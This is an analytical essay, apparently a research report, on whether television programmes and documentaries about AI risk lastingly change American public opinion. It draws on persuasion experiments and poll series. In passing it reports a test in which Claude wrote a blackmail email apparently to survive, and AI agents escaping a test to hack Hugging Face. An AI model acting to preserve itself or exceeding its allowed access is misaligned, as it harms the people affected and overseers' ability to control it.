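A bigger problem is that the averages may not apply to the general public, because 15 of the 18 experiments used Mechanical Turk. Coppock ran three experiments both there and on a nationally representative sample, and in two of them persistence was much lower in the national sample. It was 12% nationally and 49% on Mechanical Turk for arguments about free trade, and 21% and 60% for the senators' statements. In the third, on articles about political polarisation, the figures were similar, at 28% and 22%. The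 two large gaps are only borderline statistically significant, but they suggest that "about half" may be too high for ordinary viewers.

### Attention, opposing messages and dropout

The effect of the same argument can last in one person and fade in another, depending on how much thought they give it. Hill and colleagues think that some people keep a running evaluation, as Lodge proposed, but that most base their answers on whatever they still remember, as in Zaller's model. That would explain why a large part of an effect fades and a small part stays.

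In an experiment by Chong and Druckman, strong arguments changed people's opinions on urban growth, but most of the change had gone 21 days later. The exception was a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking hard, and whose opinions stayed changed.

Psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s tried many ways of making persuasion last. They repeated the message, had participants write down their reactions, told them that their peers had found it convincing, and in one case delivered it in a "gruff and stern" voice. These methods often worked. Hill and colleagues take the effort involved as a sign that lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce under normal conditions.

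How long a change of opinion lasts also depends on what people hear afterwards. A reader of the Amtrak article could easily go a month without hearing about railway funding again, while someone who reads about climate change will soon meet the subject again, often from the opposing side. Voters in a campaign also keep hearing about the same subjects, as each side's advertisements reply to the other's. Later messages could explain why the climate articles in Nyhan, Porter and Wood's experiment lost their influence so quickly even though they contained plenty of information.

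Dropout can make an effect look more durable than it is. Suppose a message moves everyone equally at first, but attentive people keep 60% of the change and inattentive people keep 20%. With equal numbers of each, true persistence is 40%. If all the attentive people answer the second survey but only half of the inattentive people do, the researcher will find about 47%. Coppock and colleagues checked that people who read an article were no more likely to drop out than people who didn't. That keeps the two groups comparable, but persistence could still be overstated if inattentive people dropped out of both groups in equal numbers.

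Small follow-ups can also mislead in the other direction. Coppock describes an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a 0.71-point effect fell to 0.41 points after ten days. Only about half of the participants returned, so the later figure was not significantly different from either zero or the original 0.71. A reader told only that there was "no significant effect after ten days" would conclude that the message had worn off, though more than half of its effect may have remained.

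### Whether repetition adds up

Many messages could have a large combined effect if a small part of each one's effect lasts. Suppose a weekly story about AI raises worry by 4 points, of which 3 fade by the following week and 1 is permanent. Right after the tenth story, worry would be 13 points higher than it would have been without the stories. If all 4 points faded each week, worry would never be more than 4 points higher, though it would stay near that level as long as the stories continued.

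Hill and colleagues found both short-lived and lasting effects of advertising in the 2000 election. About half of the effect on election day came from advertisements in the final week, and the rest was left over from advertisements in the previous five weeks. They also argue that a constant flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects. A steady supply of alarming news about AI could therefore keep the public worried for years without durably changing anyone's opinion, and the worry would fall soon after the coverage stopped.

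Experiments on repetition have produced little clear evidence. Jeong and colleagues cite one in which a second exposure to partisan news added less than the first, and another in which repetition may have added nothing. In their own marijuana experiment, they compared people who read two articles from the same side with people who read only one. They couldn't detect a difference, but their estimates were so imprecise that two Fox articles could have had anywhere from about −5 to +5.7 times the effect of one.

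The reason is that the 1,192 people in this part of the experiment were split among nine combinations of articles over the two weeks, with no more than 148 people in any combination. The researchers were also looking for a small difference between two small effects. They calculated that a new experiment with nine combinations would need 36,439 people. A simpler version with one news outlet and three combinations would still need 12,146.

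Even those numbers are enough only if the second article works as well as the first. If it adds only half as much, researchers need four times as many people by the usual rule, or about 49,000 for the simplest design. Jeong and colleagues conclude that few researchers could afford a proper test. So experiments have not settled Gerbner's claim that television works through years of repetition, or Segerie's that repetition convinces people. Both could be right, and an experiment of normal size would probably miss the effect.

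### An hour of television about AI

Winfrey's 2024 special resembled the opinion articles in some places and the advertisements in others. Altman's example of a system that could improve itself at the push of a button would have been a new argument to many viewers, and Brownlee's copied voice was new information about what the technology can do. The effects of these parts are the most likely to last. Winfrey's closing remark that the stakes could not be higher added emphasis, and its effect probably faded within days. The closest match to the special in Coppock's collection is the set of minimum-wage videos, which retained 62% of their effect after ten days, but his participants were paid to take a survey.

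People watching at home were also exposed to plenty of other news about AI as soon as the programme ended. In that respect, the programme is more like the articles on climate change than the one on Amtrak, except that much of the later news about AI has also been alarming and might have reinforced the warning.

For a viewer who paid attention and heard something new, a reasonable guess is that a third to a half of the change in opinion remains after one month, and perhaps a tenth to a seventh after ten months. If the programme initially raised perceived danger by 6% of the scale, 2% to 3% would remain after one month and less than 1% after ten. For someone who was half-watching or already knew the arguments, most of the effect could disappear within a week.

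These are averages, and Coppock points out that an average can't show what happened to individuals. Persistence of 50% could mean that everybody kept half of their new worry, or that half the people kept all of it and the rest kept none. Winfrey says a single talk by Harris and Raskin changed how she thought about AI for years. That could easily be true even if most of the audience forgot the talk within a month.

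## Whether the first message outweighs later ones

People who stress first impressions of AI risk often make three claims at once:

- The first message a person meets changes their opinion more than later ones do.
- Its effect lasts.
- It weakens later messages that disagree with it.

A first impression has special influence only if it weakens the effect of later messages. The other two claims, that its effect is large and that it lasts, can be true without this. Suppose an alarming programme raises a newcomer's worry by 10 points, while a second one would add only 2 because it repeats the first. A reassuring programme might still lower their worry by the full 10 points, even a year later. The alarming programme had a large and lasting effect, yet the newcomer ends up as worried as if they had seen the reassuring one first.

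To find out whether one message weakens another, researchers have to present the same two messages in both orders and compare people's final opinions. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI risk over days or weeks, so the evidence comes from research on other topics.

### Order in lists and in court

The best-known experiments on first impressions are about people, not issues. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read lists of traits to college students and asked them to describe the person they imagined. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order.

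Most of the students who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with some faults, while most of those who heard "envious" first described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. The order also changed the meaning of the words in the middle. "Critical" tended to count in the person's favour in the first group and against him in the second.

Asch concluded that the first words set the direction of an impression and that people interpret later words to fit it. Another of his experiments, in which he asked students for synonyms of "strong", shows how this could happen. Students who had already heard that the person was kind, wise and honest offered words like "just" and "helpful", while those who had heard cruel, shrewd and unscrupulous offered "ruthless" and "overbearing". Similarly, "powerful" as a description of AI might sound promising to someone who began with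 a programme about cancer scans and threatening to someone who began with one about extinction.

Even in Asch's experiments, the first words didn't always outweigh later ones. When 24 students heard the list in both orders, one after the other, 10 said their impression had not changed, and some of them explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. In a different list, a run of good traits ended with "evasive". Some students ignored the word, but others abandoned the impression they had formed.

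Later testing has also found the order effect, but it is small. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) gives the example of a person described as "fun, witty, and vicious", whom people typically rate more favourably than one described as "vicious, witty, and fun". FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Sullivan found a small primacy effect. Sullivan found no evidence for one possible explanation, that listeners expect a speaker to put the most important thing first.

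The effect also depends on when researchers ask for a judgement. According to *Number averaging behavior*, primacy appears mainly when people give a single judgement at the end. Other kinds of response produce either no order effect or a recency effect. Researchers studying first impressions of AI could therefore remove the effect they want to measure if they survey people after each programme.

Experiments on the order of arguments gave less consistent results than those on the order of traits. *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that in the many persuasion experiments Carl Hovland's group ran at Yale after the Second World War, some results favoured the first speaker, some the last and some neither. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain much of the inconsistency. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, they edited the transcript of a lawsuit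 over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material came in one block and all the defence's in another. They varied which side came first, whether a week passed between the two sides, and whether another week passed before people gave their opinion.

| | Opinion given straight after the second side | Opinion given a week after the second side |
|---|---|---|
| **Second side followed at once** | No clear order effect | Primacy: the first side did better |
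| **Second side came a week later** | Recency: the second side did better | No clear order effect |

Forgetting can explain the bottom row. When a week separated the two sides, people had forgotten much of the first while the second was still fresh, so the second did better. A week later they had forgotten much of both. People forget fastest soon after learning something, so by then the second side had lost most of its advantage.

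Forgetting can't explain why the first side did better in the top row, because both sides were almost equally old by the time people gave their opinion. The first side may have shaped how people understood the second, as Asch would have expected, or people may have paid less attention to the second because they were tired or had already made up their minds.

On television, then, a first impression is more likely to matter within a programme than between programmes. In Winfrey's 2024 special, Altman's interview came first and the critics of the industry came later. If her programme worked like the trial, Altman would have had a slight advantage among viewers who discussed it a week later. But a trial has two clear sides, while Winfrey's seven guests mostly talked about different things.

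When two programmes air weeks apart, the earlier one is at a disadvantage because its effect has had time to fade. Suppose each moves opinion by 6 points, in opposite directions, and 40% of the first one's effect remains when the second airs. The first effect is then down to 2.4 points, so the first programme would have to reduce the second's effect by 60% for the two to cancel out that evening. A first impression could therefore weaken later messages substantially and still have less influence on opinion than they do.

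### When the evidence turns out to be false

Belief perseverance can also keep an early message influential. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated the effect in two experiments with 204 female students. The students had to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told them they had done well or badly regardless of their answers, and later revealed that the scores had been assigned at random.

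Participants understood this, but those who had "succeeded" still thought they were better at the task than those who had "failed". So did observers who had watched the test and overheard the explanation. A longer explanation, which also described how false impressions tend to survive in this way, generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

These were beliefs about personal ability, which people may have emotional reasons to keep. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) chose a question few students care about, whether people who take risks make good firefighters. Sixty Stanford students read two invented case studies. Half read that the risk-taker was the successful firefighter, and half read that the cautious one was. Everyone wrote an explanation of the pattern, and then two-thirds learned that the cases were fictitious.

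Afterwards the students estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones do:

| Average estimate | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who still believed the cases | +51.8 points | −14.2 points | 66.0 points |
| Students who knew the cases were fictitious | +36.0 points | −1.3 points | 37.3 points |

About 57% of the gap remained after the researchers withdrew all the evidence, and about 71% remained on two other measures. Anderson and colleagues think the written explanations were partly responsible. Once a student has thought of a reason why risk-takers make good firefighters, the reason still seems sensible after the examples are withdrawn. A documentary that gets viewers to work out for themselves how AI might escape human control could have a similar effect, even if its most striking example later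 proves misleading.

News reports can have the same kind of lasting effect. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, had 64 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. For two groups, the fifth message said a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Everyone then answered questions such as why the fire had been so intense.

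| Group | Answers that implied careless storage, per person | Mentions of paint or gas, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the next message | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Correction seven messages later | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Never read the false report | 1.3 | 1.0 |

More than 90% of the students in the correction groups remembered the correction, but they didn't use it when they explained the fire. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

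*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports that correcting a false report immediately worked no better than correcting it later, so the delay did not explain why the report kept its influence. The false information kept its influence when it explained what had happened, but not when the text mentioned it only in passing. Giving readers another plausible cause reduced its influence. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people also relied less on outdated information if they had first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect.

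The effect may be smaller than the first experiments suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the warehouse study online with 44 French speakers. Participants who had read the false report gave it 21.7 out of 60 points as an explanation, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 1.3.

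These findings suggest that a critic might answer an alarming story about AI more effectively by offering another explanation for what happened. Someone who hears that Claude wrote a blackmail email will want to know why. If the critic says only that the test was artificial, that person still has just one explanation, that the model wanted to survive. Explaining how the test's design encouraged blackmail would give them another.

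But these experiments aren't a fair test of whether the first message outweighs later ones, because no group received the same information in the opposite order. They also tested what happens when a claim is withdrawn, while in most disputes about AI risk both sides stand by what they said. Yann LeCun, for example, calls the danger exaggerated, while Yoshua Bengio stands by his argument that it is serious.

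### Public issues, where the latest message usually wins

Political arguments are closer to the AI debate, since each side keeps making its case. According to *Dynamic public opinion* from The Journalist's Resource, most earlier experiments tested messages at a single moment and found that competing messages received together can cancel each other out. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman separated the two sides' messages by days or weeks. Most people then followed the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded.

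The exceptions were people who formed their opinions as they went along. In an experiment on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to do this by asking how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Others rated how dynamic the wording was, which didn't require an opinion. When participants later received the opposing argument, the first group gave more weight to what they had heard earlier, while the second group followed the newer argument.

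In an invented example, an alarming message counts for +2 and a later reassuring one for −2. A person who judges from memory has forgotten three-quarters of the alarming message by the time the reassuring one arrives, so their answer is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Someone who keeps a running judgement is still at +2 when the reassuring message arrives. They end up at 0 if they accept it in full, and at +1 if they give it half weight because it contradicts what they already think. A running judgement therefore preserves the first message's effect even when the message is forgotten, but the first message outweighs the second only if people also resist the second.

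This makes the viewer's state of mind more important than which programme they saw first. Someone who half-watches a special about AI has probably not formed a judgement that could resist later messages, but someone who argues about it afterwards, or has to decide whether to cancel a subscription, may well have. At her 2026 town hall, Winfrey and her guests asked people to take action, and those requests could have had a more lasting effect than the programme's warnings, though nobody has tested this.

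The closest parallel to AI is Druckman and Toby Bolsen's work on how people form opinions about technologies that are new to them. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), they tested opinions on genetically modified (GM) food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy and medicine. Participants formed an initial opinion, then read more facts about the same technology roughly ten days later.

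People's early opinions affected how they judged those facts. Supporters of GM food considered favourable information strong and unfavourable information weak, and opponents did the reverse. Both also tended to treat neutral information as support for their own side. At the first stage, adding a fact to an argument barely made it more persuasive, and people's values and other background characteristics mattered at least as much as what they knew.

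This is good evidence that an early opinion on a technology can weaken the effect of later messages. It is less clear that the first *message* does so, because someone with strong values or little trust in science will already have an opinion that didn't come from a programme. A viewer who dislikes technology companies might dismiss Altman's reassurances whether or not they had first seen a documentary about extinction. The two technologies also differ from AI in an important way, because few people have ever knowingly handled a carbon nanotube, while more than a billion people use AI and can compare what they hear about it with what they see.

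The evidence on public issues is therefore mixed. An opinion that people have thought about can distort how they interpret what they hear next, but most people don't form such an opinion from a single message. The later message also outweighed the first when sceptical articles undid the effect of the climate reporting.

### The newcomers at Harvard

Results from the Harvard talk support the claim that a message changes newcomers' views most. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk the most, and their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers started with much the same estimates as people who knew the subject well, but tended to give higher estimates than them after the talk.

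Confidence matters here because a person who feels sure of a new opinion may argue with the next speaker instead of listening. But no second speaker argued the opposite view, and the newcomers' confidence may have faded as quickly as their worry.

The people who already knew the subject well barely changed their opinions. Their first impressions may have made them resistant, or they may already have known Soares's arguments. A talk giving them good reasons for optimism that they had never heard could separate these explanations. If they still didn't change their minds, that would suggest their existing opinions made them resistant. If they changed their minds as much as newcomers did, their earlier opinions evidently had little influence.

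### The experiment nobody has run

A proper test would start with people who have heard little or nothing about AI being dangerous. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to watch an alarming programme and the other half a reassuring one of similar length and quality. Three or four weeks later, each group would watch the other programme. Researchers would hold the final interview at least a month after that, when the short-lived effects of both programmes had gone.

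By then everyone would have seen the same two programmes. If first impressions weaken later messages, the people who saw the alarming programme first should be more worried than the others. If the latest message has more influence, they should be less worried. If order doesn't matter, the two groups should give the same answers, which is what the bottom right-hand corner of Miller and Campbell's table would predict.

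The difference between the two groups would probably be small. Suppose each programme moves opinion by 0.3 standard deviations when people see it first, but only 0.2 when they see it second, because it competes with an earlier impression. Right after the second programme, people who saw the alarming one first would be 0.1 above their starting point, and people who saw it second would be 0.1 below theirs, a gap of 0.2. If half of every effect then fades, the gap in the last interview is 0.1. The gap would be this small even with a considerable first-impression effect, in which seeing the first programme reduced the effect of the second by a third.

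To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The required sample size counts only people who complete the last interview. If 60% of recruits do so, each group needs about 2,600 people at the start, or 5,200 in all. If only 40% do, the total is about 7,850. Detecting a gap half as large would require four times as many people.

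Researchers could save some money by asking participants about AI before the first programme and adjusting for their answers. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's first and last answers, the number of finishers needed in each group falls by a quarter, to about 1,180. But a question about AI and extinction introduces the idea that participants are supposed to meet for the first time in the programme. Asking questions between the two programmes would be even riskier, because people who have to state an opinion may form one they would not otherwise have. One solution is to question only a random part of each group before the end, and check whether those people's final answers differ from everyone else's.

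With only two groups, researchers also couldn't be sure what caused any primacy effect, because people might pay less attention to the second programme. To check this, they could show some participants a cookery programme before the reassuring one about AI. If the reassuring programme works just as well after the alarming programme as after the cookery one, the alarming programme hasn't weakened its effect. Comparing two effects is less precise than comparing two final answers, so each group would have to be about twice as large to detect a difference of the same size.

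Finding participants may be the hardest part. If one adult in ten still knew little enough to take part, researchers would need to screen about 52,000 people to recruit 5,200. They could instead choose a specific danger that few people have heard of, as Druckman and Bolsen did when they asked about carbon nanotubes. Participants would still bring their general feelings about AI, but they would be hearing both sides of that argument for the first time.

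## Whether programmes show up in national opinion

Suppose 5 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States watch a programme about AI, and 10% of them go from unworried to worried. Those 500,000 people would raise the national share of worried adults by about 0.2 percentage points, or by 0.1 if half of the effect fades. The audience size and the 10% are invented, because nobody has published either figure for Winfrey's special. The 10% is also high compared with the effects found in experiments on AI messages.

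Ordinary polls can't detect a change this small. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points. At the same rate of persuasion, a programme would need about 110 million adult viewers, more than two in five adults, to move opinion that far. Two polls would each need nearly a million respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point change. Asking respondents whether they had watched wouldn't help much, since a poll of 1,000 people would include about 19 viewers.

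This is a problem for claims about famous broadcasts, such as Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the 1983 nuclear-war film *The Day After* affected American opinion. For two ordinary polls to detect its effect, the film would have needed either a vast audience or to be much more persuasive than the film in this example.

### How a small audience could matter more

Many people who never watch a programme still see a clip, read about it or hear about it from a friend. Another invented example shows how much this could add:

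| Route | People reached | Share who become worried | Change in national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broadcast | 5 million | 10% | 0.19 points |
| Clips and news reports | 40 million | 2% | 0.30 points |
| Conversations with viewers | 10 million | 1% | 0.04 points |
| Total | | | 0.53 points |

Coverage more than doubles the effect here, although each clip persuades far fewer people than the programme does. The total is still far too small for a poll to detect. But if eight such programmes aired every year, each reaching different people, and half of each programme's effect lasted, opinion would rise by about 2 points a year. Polls would detect that trend over several years, but nobody could trace it to a particular broadcast.

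Researchers could also look for places where a programme had an unusually large audience, as Garthwaite and Moore did using sales of Winfrey's magazine. That would be difficult for *The AI Doc*, because its early sales of roughly 106,000 tickets averaged only about 135 per cinema. Even if every ticket had made one more person worried, national opinion would have moved by only 0.04 percentage points.

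### Pew's question since 2022

Polls can show whether opinion has changed, provided the pollster keeps asking the same question. But Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on AI opinion is rare and that most surveys capture a single moment.

One of the best survey series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

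| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

(Pew also asked in November 2021, with a different introduction that described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The answer then was 37%.)

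Nearly all of the change happened in less than eight months. The December 2022 survey was about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and by the following August concern had risen by 14 points. Concern went from 51% to 50% between the third and fourth surveys, when Winfrey's special aired, and from 50% to 52% between the fourth and fifth, when *The AI Doc* opened. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a change between two surveys of that precision would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

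These figures rule out a large lasting jump on this question after either programme, but not an effect of half a point. The question would also miss some kinds of change. Someone who was already more concerned than excited and became terrified would give the same answer as before, and so might someone who learned to fear superintelligence but still liked having AI in daily life.

The flat total since 2023 also hides opposite movements. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center's analysis by age, shows concern rising among the youngest adults and falling among people aged 50 to 64:

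| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Young people's views changed least in the Monmouth polls, which ended in January 2023, but have changed most since then. A programme that mainly reached one age group could therefore have contributed to a real change without affecting the national figure, although Pew's data don't link these shifts to particular programmes.

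### YouGov's questions

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will wipe out humanity, whereas Pew's question isn't about extinction. The figures below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports the 2024 survey, and YouGov (2025).

| Survey | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|
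| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The 2024 survey began eleven weeks after Winfrey's special, and concern was 10 points lower than in April 2023. This does not show that the special reassured people, because the two surveys were almost 20 months apart. Concern could have fallen long before it aired and even risen a little afterwards. The 2023 survey was also unusual because it took place days after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had received wide news coverage.

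The rise from 37% to 43% in early 2025 is only just larger than chance would easily explain. Answers to another YouGov question changed much more. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It was 46% in YouGov (2026), a survey that began on March 31, when *The AI Doc* had been in cinemas for less than a week. Most of the rise happened before the public could see the film and before Winfrey's second programme about AI.

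YouGov recorded a 13-point rise over roughly the same months in which Pew recorded no change. Both results can be right, because someone can come to think AI will damage society without changing how they feel about using it every day. Anyone looking for the effect of a programme broadcast in early 2025 could therefore appear to find one in YouGov's data but not in Pew's.

Each of the competing views of media influence also fits one of the poll series. Pew's national figures jumped while the idea was spreading and then settled, as people who stress first encounters would expect. Figures for the extinction question were high during a burst of news and lower later, which fits the view that effects fade. The steady increase among young people looks more like the result of repetition. Poll trends are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, since each can produce several different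 curves.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 asked

Several large polls appeared in September and October 2026, while people were publicly arguing about whether to slow AI down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about scientific advances.

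*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Only 26% dismissed AI leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt.

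"Terrified" goes well beyond what those answers show, since a person can consider a disaster possible and not think about it much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer. Twenty-seven percent said human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it was likely and also ranked AI that highly. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among voters in general.

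In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good. People were more evenly divided about their own lives, with 50% saying AI was good for them and 49% bad. One-third saw a "high risk" of human extinction, the smallest share for any of the risks in the report:

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | See a high risk |
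|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

These polls can't reliably be read as a trend, and doing so would give contradictory accounts of the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. For example, 27% of voters in a survey before the hack called extinction likely, while about 66% of respondents in a survey after it saw at least a "moderate" chance. The second figure could be higher simply because the survey set a lower threshold.

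Polls on the speed of AI development show little apparent change in opinion. YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1 found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the autumn, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% for a similar question from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Although the questions were similar, the answer choices probably differed, since only 1% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in the AP-NORC poll. Neither comparison can measure the effect of the hack.

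Even questions from the same pollster can be easy to confuse. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 43% from YouGov's June 2025 question about AI.

### What else could have moved opinion

ChatGPT and the coverage of it are the most likely explanations for the large rise Pew measured in 2023. The timing fits, and news about AI reached far more people than any documentary. But coverage, use of the chatbot and talk about it among friends all increased together, so we can't tell from the rise which of them people were reacting to.

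*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that about half of American adults used AI chatbots by February 2026, substantially more than in summer 2024, and that roughly a quarter used them daily. Pew's measure of overall concern barely moved in that period. If using a chatbot strongly reassured or alarmed people, overall concern should have changed, unless something else offset the effect.

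The link between use and opinion also depends on the question asked. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive impact on society, and 27% expected a negative one. But in YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Users may see more of what AI can do and find that both useful and alarming. People who were already fascinated by AI may also have been the first to use it and to read about its dangers.

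Fear of job losses is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the rise in general concern about AI among young adults. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the same period in which their general concern rose. Among all adults, the share expecting job losses rose from 64% to 71%. But among people aged 50 to 64, it also rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points.

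Workers also have not become much more worried about their own jobs. YouGov found that 35% were concerned in July 2023 that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours. The figure was 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry varied far more, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 41% in spring 2026. So people could have formed a general expectation of job losses from the news without feeling threatened themselves, but they could equally have formed it from watching younger relatives struggle to find work.

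The conflict over data centres has little to do with extinction but may have made people more hostile to AI as a whole. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the year to September. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Someone who says AI is bad for society may be thinking of a planned data centre rather than anything they saw in a documentary.

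### The incidents of 2026

If fear of AI has risen recently, the most obvious explanation other than the autumn documentaries is the Hugging Face hack, which gave Americans an example of AI systems escaping a test and attacking a real company. In October, a high share of Americans saw a serious risk of AI hacking secure systems, which fits this explanation. However, ABC's report gives no earlier figure for that question, and people worried about cyberattacks before AI agents could carry them out.

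The best trend data end too early to show whether the hack changed public opinion. Pew's last survey finished on June 28, before the hack, and YouGov's published figures on AI's effect on society stop in April. Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey ran from June 16 to July 19, so it probably caught little of the reaction. When Engagious described the hack to focus groups in August, most participants had not heard of it, so any large effect on the public probably came later.

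By September there was other alarming news besides the hack. According to Landymore, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The Politico and CBS polls came out within days. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from the same period. Even if they had repeated a question exactly, pollsters would have struggled to separate the effect of the hack from that of the warnings, or the effect of a film such as *AI Gone Wild* from that of the incident it described.

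The timing rules out some explanations. A documentary released in 2026 can't have caused the rise in concern in 2023, and the July hack can't explain why 65% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in early June.

### News habits and political loyalties

If programmes and news outlets shape opinion, people with different media habits might hold different views. Walter, Ophir and colleagues examined this using the Annenberg panel's ratings of AI scientists on qualities such as honesty and prudence. They calculated what percentage of the variation in those ratings could be predicted from a person's ideology and choice of outlets together. The scale runs from 0%, where knowing both is no help, to 100%, where it predicts everyone's rating exactly.

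| Ratings of | Earlier survey | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | 16.5% (February 2024) | 6.7% |
| Scientists in general | 35.3% (February 2024) | 37.7% |
| Climate scientists | 49.1% (November 2023) | not measured |

The panel members described their media habits in March 2023, almost two years before the last survey. Some had presumably changed channels since, which could make their 2023 answers less useful for predicting their later opinions. That is unlikely to explain most of the drop for AI scientists, because the same answers predicted views of scientists in general slightly better in 2025 than in 2024.

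Other explanations are harder to exclude. Many people may have had only a vague impression of AI scientists and answered almost at random, which would make their answers hard to predict. The outlets may also have become more alike in their coverage of AI. And because people choose outlets that suit them, predicting their views from their media use doesn't measure the media's influence. Walter and colleagues call for research on whether the relationship between media use and these views is causal.

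A group can also think well of AI scientists and still fear AI. Liberals rated AI scientists more favourably than conservatives did, although the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale between 2024 and 2025. Yet liberals have since become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026.

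Other polls that autumn also found a political divide, though its size varied with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. ABC asked a stricter question, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

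Ortutay and Sanders report that voters in both parties still worried about AI, and that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to ABC News, and had opposed slowing its development. His supporters therefore had a political reason to discount warnings they might have accepted from the same television programme two years earlier.
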